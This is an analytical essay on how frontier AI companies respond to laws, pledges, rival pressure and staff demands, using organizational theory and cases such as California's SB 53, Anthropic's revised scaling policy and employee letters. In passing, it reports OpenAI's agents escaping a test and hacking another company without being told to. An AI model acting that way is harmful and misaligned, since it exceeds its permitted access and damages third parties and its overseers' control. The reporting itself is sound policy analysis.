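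California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size. If Larkfield had worldwide revenue of $20 billion, the European maximum of 3 percent of revenue would be $600 million, 600 times the Californian maximum for one violation. Oliver's predictor of legal coercion suggests that compliance would be much weaker in California, unless breaking the law matters to companies regardless of the size of the fine.

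The act may do more by informing the state than by fining companies. Every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using unreleased models internally. The act also protects employees who report serious dangers, which gives the state a better source of information than an outside inspector. A company that made false claims about its compliance would therefore have to worry about its staff as well as the attorney general.

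At first, it was harder to say what compliance meant. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for corporate lawyers, noted that the state hadn't yet released its official system for reporting incidents. The act gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they "discover" it but doesn't define the term, and the guide advised companies to define it themselves. A developer that counts from when an engineer first suspects an incident will report sooner than one that waits for its lawyers to confirm what happened, but both could reasonably claim to have met the deadline.

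Some larger questions were still open in November 2026. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the act as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the claims. The report's list of choices California had to make includes how detailed a framework must be and even which companies such policies should cover.

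The careers of those writers also illustrate how ideas about compliance spread. One has since moved to the California office that receives the incident reports and another to Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI. Both the regulator and the regulated companies now employ people who helped form the group's view of what a good framework contains. In the studies of equal employment law, personnel professionals carried one idea of compliance from employer to employer in much the same way.

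Like California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of this kind, the RAISE Act and SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute comparison of the three states, finds that all of them rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. A developer that already publishes a framework for California can presumably reuse much of it, so publishing one for New York will be weak evidence that New York can change conduct. It would be more informative if a company changed something that only New York or Illinois requires.

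Binding rules have also met open opposition. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their systems. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. According to Mondaq's *California's GenAI Data Training Compliance Law AB 2013*, the company argued that the law would force it to reveal proprietary datasets. In Oliver's terms the lawsuit is a challenge, but it doesn't show whether xAI also complied while the case continued.

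Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that OpenAI had opposed the act but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, after OpenAI's models had escaped a test and hacked another company. The request was an attempt to influence the law, and it doesn't show how well OpenAI was complying with the existing version.

### Classifying the acts

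The table applies the earlier procedure to the acts described above. It leaves out intent because public evidence doesn't establish the motive for any act.

| Demand | Act | Did practice change? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023: report on models | All 16 signatories described their models' capabilities | Probably little, since selling a model requires it | Compliance |
| White House, 2023: protect model weights | Eleven signatories published no adequate evidence | Unknown | Unclassified, because silence could hide either good or bad security |
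| Seoul, 2024: publish a safety framework | Twelve companies published one | They produced a document; its use needs separate evidence | Compliance in form, late or incomplete in some cases |
| Seoul, 2024: the same | IBM summarized its existing practices | No sign of it | Compromise |
| Seoul, 2024: the same | Six signatories had published nothing by December 2025 | No public sign of it | Dismissal, if they still trained frontier models |
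| European Commission, 2025: sign the code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed | Unknown | Compliance with the request to sign |
| European Commission, 2025: the same | Meta refused publicly | No change needed | Defiance |
| EU AI Act: publish a training summary | More than 30 companies had published none by August 2026 | No | Dismissal, unless the longer deadline applied |
| California, AB 2013: publish a training summary | xAI sued | Unknown | Challenge |
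| White House, 2026: sign the accord | Six companies signed | Too early to tell | Compliance with the request to sign |

Outright defiance is rare in this list. Companies that dislike a voluntary demand can often sign it and then do nothing, which attracts less attention than refusing. The two companies that objected publicly faced a law or a code tied to one. A company that expects a regulator to hold it to a document has good reason to read it closely and object early. This fits the suggestion that coercion can increase both compliance and open opposition, although two cases are too few to establish it.

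An analyst who replaced the "unknown" entries with guesses could make legal force look very effective by assuming that silent companies obey the law, or very weak by assuming that they don't.

### When a document changes practice

Suppose Larkfield publishes a framework in which it promises to test, before release, whether each model can help with biological weapons. The document alone shows only that Larkfield formally accepted the demand. An outsider would want the dates and results of the tests on a particular model to judge whether the framework affected Larkfield's work. The strongest evidence would be a bad test result that delayed a release the sales department wanted.

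Short and Toffel examined what facilities did after making a commitment, including their compliance results, which most research on AI companies does not do. Wang and colleagues had only the companies' own publications, and METR's lists record whether a framework exists. Counting documents is still useful, because a company that publishes a specific promise gives its critics and employees something to hold it to. In California, a materially false statement about compliance can now also bring a penalty.

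But a company can also change its framework. California's act lets each large developer write and revise its own, as long as it reports major changes within 30 days. Anthropic removed a pledge to pause development from its safety policy in February 2026, less than two months after the act took effect. A developer that fully follows a weakened framework complies with the law, even though its practice may have moved further from what the law's supporters hoped for.

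Inspection could close part of the gap between documents and practice. Under the European law, the Commission can run its own evaluation of a model, whereas the accord relies on an evaluator that the company selects. California's quarterly summaries may also reveal real changes in how developers manage risk, but they are confidential, so the public could learn later than officials that the law was working.

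### Comparing a law with a pledge

If more companies obey SB 53 than kept the Seoul commitments, or fewer, the difference can't simply be credited to legal force, because their terms differ. The Seoul text included a promise not to deploy a model whose risks were intolerable. SB 53 requires a company to publish and follow rules that it writes for itself. A company could find the law easier to obey than the pledge even if nobody enforced either.

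The Seoul commitments and SB 53 also cover different companies. All twenty Seoul signatories chose to sign, while SB 53 requires frameworks only from developers above its thresholds for computing power and revenue. Many of those developers had published frameworks before the law existed. The signatories that hadn't were mostly smaller or based outside the United States, so some may fall below a threshold. If every company covered by the act now has a framework, the law may have worked, or it may have covered the companies most likely to have one anyway. This distinction matters because, as Short and Toffel's finding about poor compliers suggests, the organizations that most need a rule may be the least likely to adopt it by choice.

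Timing also makes the law's effect hard to isolate. By 2026 frameworks had become normal, customers expected them, and serious incidents had drawn attention to the risks. The voluntary spread of frameworks and the legitimacy companies expected to gain from complying would both have pushed them toward compliance that year without any new law. Separating these influences from the law's would require comparing developers that faced the same events but different legal duties, and there are too few frontier developers for that comparison to be convincing.

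The European training summaries offer a cleaner test. Suppliers had the same duty before and after August 2, 2026, but the Commission could enforce it only after that date. If many suppliers that received a request now publish summaries, while similar suppliers with the same deadline but no request do not, the request may well be the cause. Researchers would still need to allow for the possibility that the AI Office approached the least cooperative suppliers first. They would also need the suppliers' names, which the Commission has so far not disclosed.

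## Conflicting demands and rivals who do not comply

A law that binds every developer reduces the worry that a rival will gain by ignoring it, but a voluntary demand does not. A developer that wants to meet a voluntary demand may find that its investors and customers want something else and that its competitors are not complying. Oliver expected conflicting demands to produce resistance but did not specify which kind, and Pache and Santos tried to do so.

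### Conflict and conformity in the fashion industry

Few researchers have tried to measure conflicting pressure directly. The Nordic fashion survey in *From Resistance to Opportunity-Seeking* is an exception. In autumn 2011 interviewers telephoned fashion companies in five countries and spoke mostly to top managers. About a fifth of the companies they approached took part, for a total of 400 interviews.

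Each manager considered seven groups: customers, owners, suppliers, employees, public authorities, the local community and competitors. For each group, the manager rated how much social and environmental responsibility that group demanded and chose one of five descriptions of the company's usual reaction. Pedersen and Gwozdz treated a company's most frequent reaction as its dominant response, and could identify one for 340 companies.

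| Usual reaction to demands | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Try to go beyond existing and planned requirements | 41 | 12.1% |
| Try to predict requirements and meet them early | 79 | 23.2% |
| Try to live up to all requirements | 203 | 59.7% |
| Try to relax requirements as far as possible | 8 | 2.4% |
| Try to avoid having to meet requirements | 9 | 2.7% |

Only 17 companies, or 5 percent, described themselves as resisting. The true figure is probably higher, since managers have reason not to tell a telephone interviewer that their company avoids its responsibilities. Pedersen and Gwozdz acknowledged this risk and noted that companies with little to report may have declined to take part.

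As Oliver predicted, companies were more likely to conform when the demands on them were consistent. Each additional point of consistency, on a ten-point scale, multiplied the odds of conforming by about 1.4. For a company with an average chance of conforming, that is a rise from about 60 to 68 percent. But of the 137 companies that didn't simply conform, 120 tried to do more than others asked of them, or to do it sooner.

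The survey can't show whether conflict encourages one kind of resistance more than another. Its sample of seventeen companies is too small, and the answers don't match Oliver's categories. For example, "relaxing" a requirement could mean negotiation or manipulation, and "avoiding" one could mean lobbying against it.

### What the survey counted as conflict

The survey's best-known result is that inconsistency within groups mattered and inconsistency between groups did not. Both measures were narrower than their names suggest.

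The interviewers measured consistency within a group by asking whether its social and environmental requirements fitted its other requirements, such as price and quality. A low score therefore means that the same customers want clean cotton and want it cheap. The survey didn't measure disagreement between customers who want clean cotton and customers who want cheap cotton. In Larkfield's case, the equivalent would be a single large customer that insists on both three months of safety tests and delivery in six weeks.

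Pedersen and Gwozdz measured conflict between groups by subtracting the pressure from the least demanding group from the pressure from the most demanding one. This captures differences in strength but not in direction. If the regulator presses Larkfield very hard to publish its test results and its customers press equally hard for secrecy, the measured conflict is zero. If the owners care a great deal about safety and the competitors hardly mention it, the measured conflict is large, even though the two groups don't disagree. The null result is therefore weak evidence against Oliver, who had contradictory demands in mind.

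The evidence supports only the more modest finding that companies are less likely to simply comply when a group's ethical demands conflict with its commercial ones. Frontier developers face much the same conflict, because their customers and investors want models that are safe but also want them released before a rival's.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, originally included a promise that did not depend on what rivals did. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures.

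Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards in May 2025, including filters that block dangerous material on chemical and biological weapons. It considered the cost reasonable, so it had apparently not yet had to choose between stopping and breaking its pledge.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Regardless of what others do, Anthropic promises to keep its protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as its existing ones, and to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes safety goals, which it grades itself on but doesn't regard as hard commitments. As for the industry-wide recommendations, the company says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

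An appendix on competitors still contains a promise to delay. It applies to "highly capable" models, currently defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
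| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that its risks are contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts one much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Competitors are close behind, and at least one lacks strong safeguards | No promise to delay |

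The last row isn't in the policy, but it follows from the other three. Anthropic was worried enough about the situation in that row to rewrite the document.

Both promises to delay depend on good evidence about other companies, and Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough to tell which situation applies. Without that evidence, neither promise tends to bind it. If a rival is secretive, for example, Anthropic would have trouble showing that it was required to wait, whether the rival had excellent safeguards or none.

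Going ahead still carries some obligations. If Anthropic thinks the industry is creating a high level of risk and justifies its own part by pointing to rivals, it must explain the comparison in its risk report. Its board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must then explicitly approve the report. In April 2026, Anthropic also clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). That will reassure people who already trust the company, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to anything that others could hold it to.

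### Are rivals a good enough reason?

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* identifies a collective action problem as the company's main justification. The danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If Anthropic stopped while others continued with weaker safeguards, the careless companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats an Anthropic executive's remark to TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

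When a rival ignores a demand, an organization has more to lose by complying, because its customers and investors can go elsewhere. Strictly speaking, though, the rival is not making a conflicting demand of its own.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in the post that announced the change. Tests were too crude to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. A model could pass the quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low but didn't prove it was high. By the time a slower laboratory trial ended, more powerful models were available. The federal government had also shown little interest in safety. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company alone. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research organization, called the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible" and said it would probably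 require help from the national security community.

Oliver expected uncertainty to encourage conformity, and in one respect it did. When Anthropic couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it installed the stricter safeguards as a precaution. But the same uncertainty weakened its case for action by other companies and governments, which made it more likely that Anthropic would have to act alone later.

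The collective action argument is strong if rivals would advance at the same speed whatever Anthropic did. Suppose Larkfield has five competitors that will each build a dangerous model within three months. If Larkfield stops, the public gains little. But if the five are hurrying because Larkfield is ahead, a pause at Larkfield could slow them all. The newsletter writer thezvi makes this objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* to Anthropic's broader strategy of setting an example while in the lead. He argues that Anthropic induces others to race by racing itself, and that a company in second place could set the same example. Neither side can observe what the rivals would have done otherwise, so the argument rests on a guess about their motives.

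Competition also can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. Anthropic told Business Insider that competition had since become more intense, according to Firstpost. The pledge had also demanded little of Anthropic while nothing was likely to trigger it, but the capability levels at which it might require the company to stop were now much closer.

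This is why the change angered critics. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its commitments, and some decided that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic can fairly reply that it had always called the policy a living document and had revised it several times. But the pledge was valuable mainly for when keeping it would hurt, and it was hardly surprising that rivals might not stop. Anthropic had hoped that by then governments would see the danger and coordinate.

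### Compromise, avoidance or open revision

Classifying the rewrite in Oliver's typology requires identifying the demand and who made it. The demand was that Anthropic hold back any model it couldn't adequately protect, whatever its rivals did. Its source is harder to identify because Anthropic had made the rule itself, but by 2026 outsiders had come to expect the company to keep it.

There is a good case for calling the new version a compromise. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, added risk reports and outside reviews, and promised to delay in some circumstances. It also made part of its conformity conditional, which meets the earlier test for bargaining. But no competitor negotiated or agreed to these terms, so the appendix is closer to a standing offer than a bargain.

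Avoidance describes the rewrite less well, because Anthropic didn't conceal the change. It published the new text, explained it and acknowledged that parts of the old approach hadn't worked. It had considered defining the later safety levels so loosely that it could easily comply, which would have been decoupling, but rejected this because it would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. A critic could still call the rewrite an escape, since Anthropic changed the rules before they applied and so never had to break them.

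The rewrite is closer to openly admitting that the formal structure doesn't fit the work, an option Meyer and Rowan considered. The critics' reaction suggests that Meyer and Rowan were right that such an admission reduces legitimacy. Oliver's typology has no separate category for openly revising a promise, but her categories can cover it as two acts. Anthropic challenged the idea that one developer should stop alone, and it compromised on the rest.

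The old rule had apparently never stopped a model, so it is unknown whether practice changed. Evidence will come if Anthropic builds a highly capable model that it can't yet make safe while a careless rival is close behind.

The company stopped fully acquiescing when it faced conflicting demands, as Oliver's theory predicts. But the theory also predicts this response when a company expects to lose money by complying. The voluntary spread of the practice predicts continued acquiescence, since rivals had made a similar promise at the Seoul summit. We can't tell from one company at one moment how much each influence mattered.

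### A call for everyone to slow down

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive asked the industry for some of the restraint that his company had declined to promise alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI systems were beginning to help build their successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also warned that more capable agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months.

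He proposed three steps and did not ask anyone to stop training models. Each company would let independent evaluators work inside it with the access of an employee. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Democratic governments would then seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The other two require partners, and some agreements between competitors would also need government help to be legal.

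This is consistent with version 3.0, since Anthropic still didn't offer to slow down alone. The evaluators could also fix a weakness in the appendix. If credible outsiders checked every leading developer's safeguards, Anthropic could more easily tell whether its rivals were careful, and it would be less able to claim it didn't know.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace itself and announced that OpenAI would also adopt embedded evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied, "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This is a much weaker idea, because a withheld model can still help to build the next one, which was half of Amodei's concern. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier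 Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reasonably concludes that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the full plan.

Governments were less receptive. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development, but Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support.

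Trump gave American developers mixed signals. He refused to slow the race, but he also signed the White House accord, under which six of them are to hire outside evaluators. A company can meet both demands unless an evaluator finds a reason to wait. It then has to decide which demand the government meant more seriously. This conflict between demands from a single source is closer to what the fashion survey measured than a conflict between a regulator and a customer would be.

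### Was OpenAI imitating or bargaining?

OpenAI's promise to match the evaluators could be imitation, a bargain, or simple agreement with a sensible proposal. The label affects how cooperative OpenAI appears, because Oliver counted imitation as acquiescence and bargaining as compromise.

A bargain requires each side to make its conduct depend on the other's. Anthropic's commitment didn't depend on OpenAI's, and Altman attached no condition in his public statement. He called the evaluators a good idea and said his company had been discussing the pace of development for weeks. On this evidence, bargaining is the weakest of the three explanations. It would become stronger if OpenAI dropped its evaluators as soon as Anthropic dropped its own, or if private messages showed that the two companies had agreed on terms.

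DiMaggio and Powell's idea that organizations imitate others out of uncertainty also fits only loosely, since OpenAI had plenty of its own ideas about evaluation. But competitors also copy each other because they want to attract the same people and customers. In a November follow-up, which thezvi quotes, Amodei described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He wrote that once a few had done this, the other companies became much more interested in the practice.

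If that is how it works, rivals copy a practice because they depend on scarce staff. However, the account comes from someone with an interest in it. thezvi also points out that a candidate who wants to seem a good fit for Anthropic may name a practice that had little to do with the decision, and a rival could then overestimate the practice's importance.

For now, it is safer to call OpenAI's promise "compliance in form" than imitation or bargaining. The evaluators' access and their freedom to publish findings will matter more than who first proposed using evaluators. Limits on the speed of progress would involve real bargaining, because no developer is likely to accept them unless its rivals do.

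Anthropic's motives are no clearer. It had confidentially filed a draft for a possible public share sale, and some readers dismissed the essay as marketing. Investors might like a reputation for caution, but they might equally worry about a chief executive who wants slower progress.

### When a government wants fewer restrictions

In the cases so far, the state mostly asks for more caution or declines to require it, but a state can also press a developer to remove safeguards. When version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy appeared, the AI News article *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports external review* mentioned recent reports of tension between Anthropic and US defence officials over safeguards on the use of advanced AI.

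Suppose Larkfield forbids customers to use its models to select targets in war, and the defence ministry, a large customer, wants the ban lifted. Larkfield's dependence on the ministry would make it more likely to give way, as would legal coercion if the ministry could exclude it from government contracts. Oliver's predictors therefore imply that Larkfield's limits on use would weaken as the state's hold over the company grew. If Larkfield's staff and outside campaigners wanted the ban kept, lifting it would be acquiescence to the ministry and a rejection of their demands. Keeping the ban would be defiance of the ministry, though many people would call it the responsible choice. A contract that allowed some military uses and excluded others would be a compromise.

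An analyst who measured safety by compliance with government would therefore get this case backwards. It is better to record what each sender wanted, including whether it wanted more or fewer restrictions, before judging the company's response.

The timing of the reports alone does not show that version 3.0 was a concession to the defence officials. The Responsible Scaling Policy deals with catastrophic risks, and Anthropic addresses other concerns in a separate usage policy. A concession about what soldiers or intelligence agencies may do with a model would more likely appear in the usage policy or in the contract.

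## Staff: does commitment inside the company change the response?

Staff who want a company to keep a ban on military targeting have more ways to press for it than outside campaigners do. They can argue in the meeting where managers decide, refuse to work on the contract, or leave. Two theories therefore predict that a company will respond more favorably to a demand from its staff than to the same demand from outsiders. Resource dependence theory predicts this because the company needs its researchers, and Pache and Santos's internal account predicts it because people committed to the demand take part in the decision.

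### The bargaining power of scarce researchers

Few people can train the most capable models, and companies compete hard to employ them. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that pay packages for the most sought-after researchers reached hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. An OpenAI investor told her that AI chief executives must prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep such people. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* contrasts these researchers with workers who are easy to replace. If a dozen top researchers threaten to walk out, the company will want to negotiate even if no law requires it to.

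But scarce staff can use this power for any purpose. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which had a duty to put the organization's mission ahead of profit, removed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he had his job back within a week. Dependence predicts that a company will do what its scarce researchers want, whether or not they want more caution.

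### What OpenAI's staff won and lost in 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It pledged the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team was strongly represented in the company's leadership, since one of its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever, was a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist. He and the other leader, Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that the team never received its 20 percent.

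Because the pledge ran for four years, a slow first year didn't strictly break it, but dissolving the team left nobody to receive the rest of the computing power. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI meant to keep the pledge when it made it. The product teams also needed computing power more than anything else, so the pledge was hard to keep.

The same month, Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements never to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, had refused to sign. Within about a week, OpenAI promised not to take back anyone's shares, removed the clause from its exit papers and released most former employees from their agreements. This was compliance, and it changed practice, since people who had kept quiet could now speak.

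OpenAI conceded little, though. It said it had never taken shares back from anyone, and the agreements had become an embarrassment. Current employees had an interest in the outcome, since most of them would leave one day, but newspapers were also following the story. Either pressure could explain the speed of the reversal.

In June 2024 the thirteen signatories of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked for more. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* records their complaint that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies. They made four requests:

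1. Companies should not forbid criticism over risks, or punish it by withholding money that staff have earned.
2. Staff should have an anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. Companies should let staff raise these concerns in public, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. Companies should not retaliate against people who reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

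OpenAI replied that it valued debate and already had an anonymous hotline. Google declined to comment. OpenAI had largely granted the first request a few weeks earlier. The fourth would have taken the most discretion from the companies, since staff would decide when a secret was important enough to reveal, and neither company publicly accepted it. California's SB 53 partly met the second by requiring large frontier developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel, although the channel needn't lead to an independent body. Because it took a statute to get that channel, it is harder to credit to the commitment of insiders.

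### Pacing the Frontier

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and later more than 1,300. The signatories warned that companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control it. They added that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone.

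Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the statement's single request. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on technical and political tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the 2026 statement as companies within about a day. Comparing this with the response to the public letter of 2023 gives only weak evidence of insiders' influence, because the two requests were very different. The 2023 letter asked the laboratories to pause for six months, while endorsing the 2026 statement didn't oblige either company to change its conduct. If governments did build the tools, the tools would apply to rivals too, which would remove the main commercial objection to slowing down.

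It is also hard to say who was pressing whom, because many of the people who might have had to answer a staff demand had also signed. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its co-founders, along with OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. In Oliver's terms, the endorsements are best classed as influence, with staff and employers on the same side and the government as the target.

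Zvi thinks the careful wording won signatures because people could sign without believing that a slowdown was already necessary or endorsing any particular view of the danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Zvi quotes at length, objected that the same wording hid what many signatories feared. "Emerging risks" could mean models that hack other companies or machines that replace humanity. His objection is fair, and it makes the endorsements less informative, because a company can easily support a phrase that readers can interpret differently.

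The government's reaction was discouraging. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying on September 8, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The signatories had asked for tools that could be used with China, so Bessent was rejecting a stronger request than they had made.

The list of names may prove more useful to researchers than the endorsements. Pache and Santos's model predicts well only if somebody has recorded the groups inside a company before a dispute starts, and the signatures provide a rough count. On launch day, signatories made up 9.8 percent of employees at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and its DeepMind laboratory, according to figures quoted by Zvi that use staff numbers from LinkedIn. If internal representation matters, Anthropic should concede the most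 when someone later asks for slower development. The measure is crude, however, because signing is safer when the chief executive has already signed.

Outsiders soon made a more demanding request, one that required the companies themselves to act. On September 4 the New York State Assembly (2026) posted an appeal for all frontier laboratories to immediately set up a jointly negotiated pacing agreement that third parties could verify. Amodei proposed something similar eight days later, as the second of his three steps. In the days between, one of his own researchers had resigned and brought the issue to a far larger audience.

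### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026 (Fortune gives the previous day), after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were racing toward AI that could improve itself and were "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Neither company immediately responded to her requests for comment.

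Coxon called for developers to coordinate. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he also suggested "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". That was a demand about conduct, and it would burden developers far more than the July statement.

He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received any of its shares. This makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing for the company, although he still held shares in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. His complaint was about what the race would lead the company to do, so it is poor evidence of past misconduct.

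Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported the researcher who resigned. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

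If Marks is right, Anthropic has internal representation, yet it keeps building more powerful models. Coxon's explanation was that his colleagues understood the stakes but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. Commitment to safety can therefore become a reason to resist a slowdown. People who agree about the danger may still disagree about whether staying ahead reduces it. Pache and Santos predict that such conflicts over means lead to compromise after internal bargaining.

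Anthropic's response fits that prediction fairly well. Four days after the resignation, Amodei published his essay on pacing and committed the company to admitting outside evaluators, but he didn't stop training. The timing suggests that staff pressure mattered but doesn't establish it, because he also faced pressure from the hacking incidents, the state legislature and the coming share sale in the same weeks. Altman had already said in July that companies might have to pace development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

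### What departures and dismissals do

Employees who resign can criticize a company more freely, but they can no longer argue for safety in its internal debates. Anthropic began in 2021 when seven people left OpenAI over its approach to safety, the kind of breakup Pache and Santos expected from a conflict over goals. Leike also went to Anthropic when he left OpenAI in 2024, and he later signed the July statement as an Anthropic employee. Each such move makes one company more receptive to safety demands and the other less so, which may partly explain why the share of signatories was three times as high at Anthropic.

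The public effect of a departure can outweigh the lost vote if colleagues stay and speak up, as Hubinger and Marks did. Other departures are harder to interpret. Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's head of safeguards research, announced his resignation on February 9, 2026, about two weeks before the company's new safety policy dropped its old pledge to pause. NE Herald's *'World in peril'* recounts that commentators suspected compromises on safety had driven him out, but the timing alone doesn't show that the two events are connected.

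Employers can also fire staff. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three employees who worked on safety for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press and said they believed they had kept to the company's norms for working with outside experts. They also wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

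OpenAI may have had good grounds, since a company that guards dangerous technology has to enforce secrecy rules. The three gave only their own side, and an outsider can't judge without the evidence OpenAI relied on. Whatever the motive, the dismissals show a gap in Pache and Santos's account. They used internal representation to explain how a company responds, but managers can change who is represented, and frightened employees may stop pressing a demand they still believe in.

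Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked OpenAI to keep Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators employee-like access. They also asked it to preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models, including by reading the reasoning that models write out as they work, and to let safety staff keep talking openly with outside experts. By November OpenAI had what Zvi, in *AI #195*, called "somewhat embedded evaluators". This partly met the first request, although OpenAI had made the promise before it fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni.

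### Cheap and expensive demands

The table orders the main demands roughly by how much they would cost the company.

| Demand | Who made it | What the company did | Did practice change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support public tools for pacing AI, 2026 | More than 1,200 staff, including executives | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it (influence on government) | The request didn't require it |
| Let former staff criticize OpenAI, 2024 | Departing staff, with press attention | OpenAI withdrew the restrictions (compliance) | Yes |
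| Protect staff who warn of risks, 2024 | Thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | OpenAI pointed to its hotline (partial compliance at most); Google declined to comment | Partly, after California required a channel |
| Give outside evaluators employee-like access, 2026 | Three dismissed OpenAI safety staff | OpenAI had already promised it (compliance in form) | Partly, by November |
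| Deliver 20 percent of computing power, 2023–2024 | The Superalignment team | OpenAI dissolved the team (dismissal or concealment, depending on intent) | Apparently not |
| Stop improving models for a time, 2026 | Coxon, and later some current staff | Anthropic promised pacing, and both companies went on training | No lasting halt |

How much a company would have to give up predicts its response better than who made the demand. Insiders got quick answers and small concessions, but the two largest demands failed, even though a co-founder backed one of them. This comparison is informal because nobody made the same demand from inside and outside at the same time, and the press was involved in nearly every dispute.

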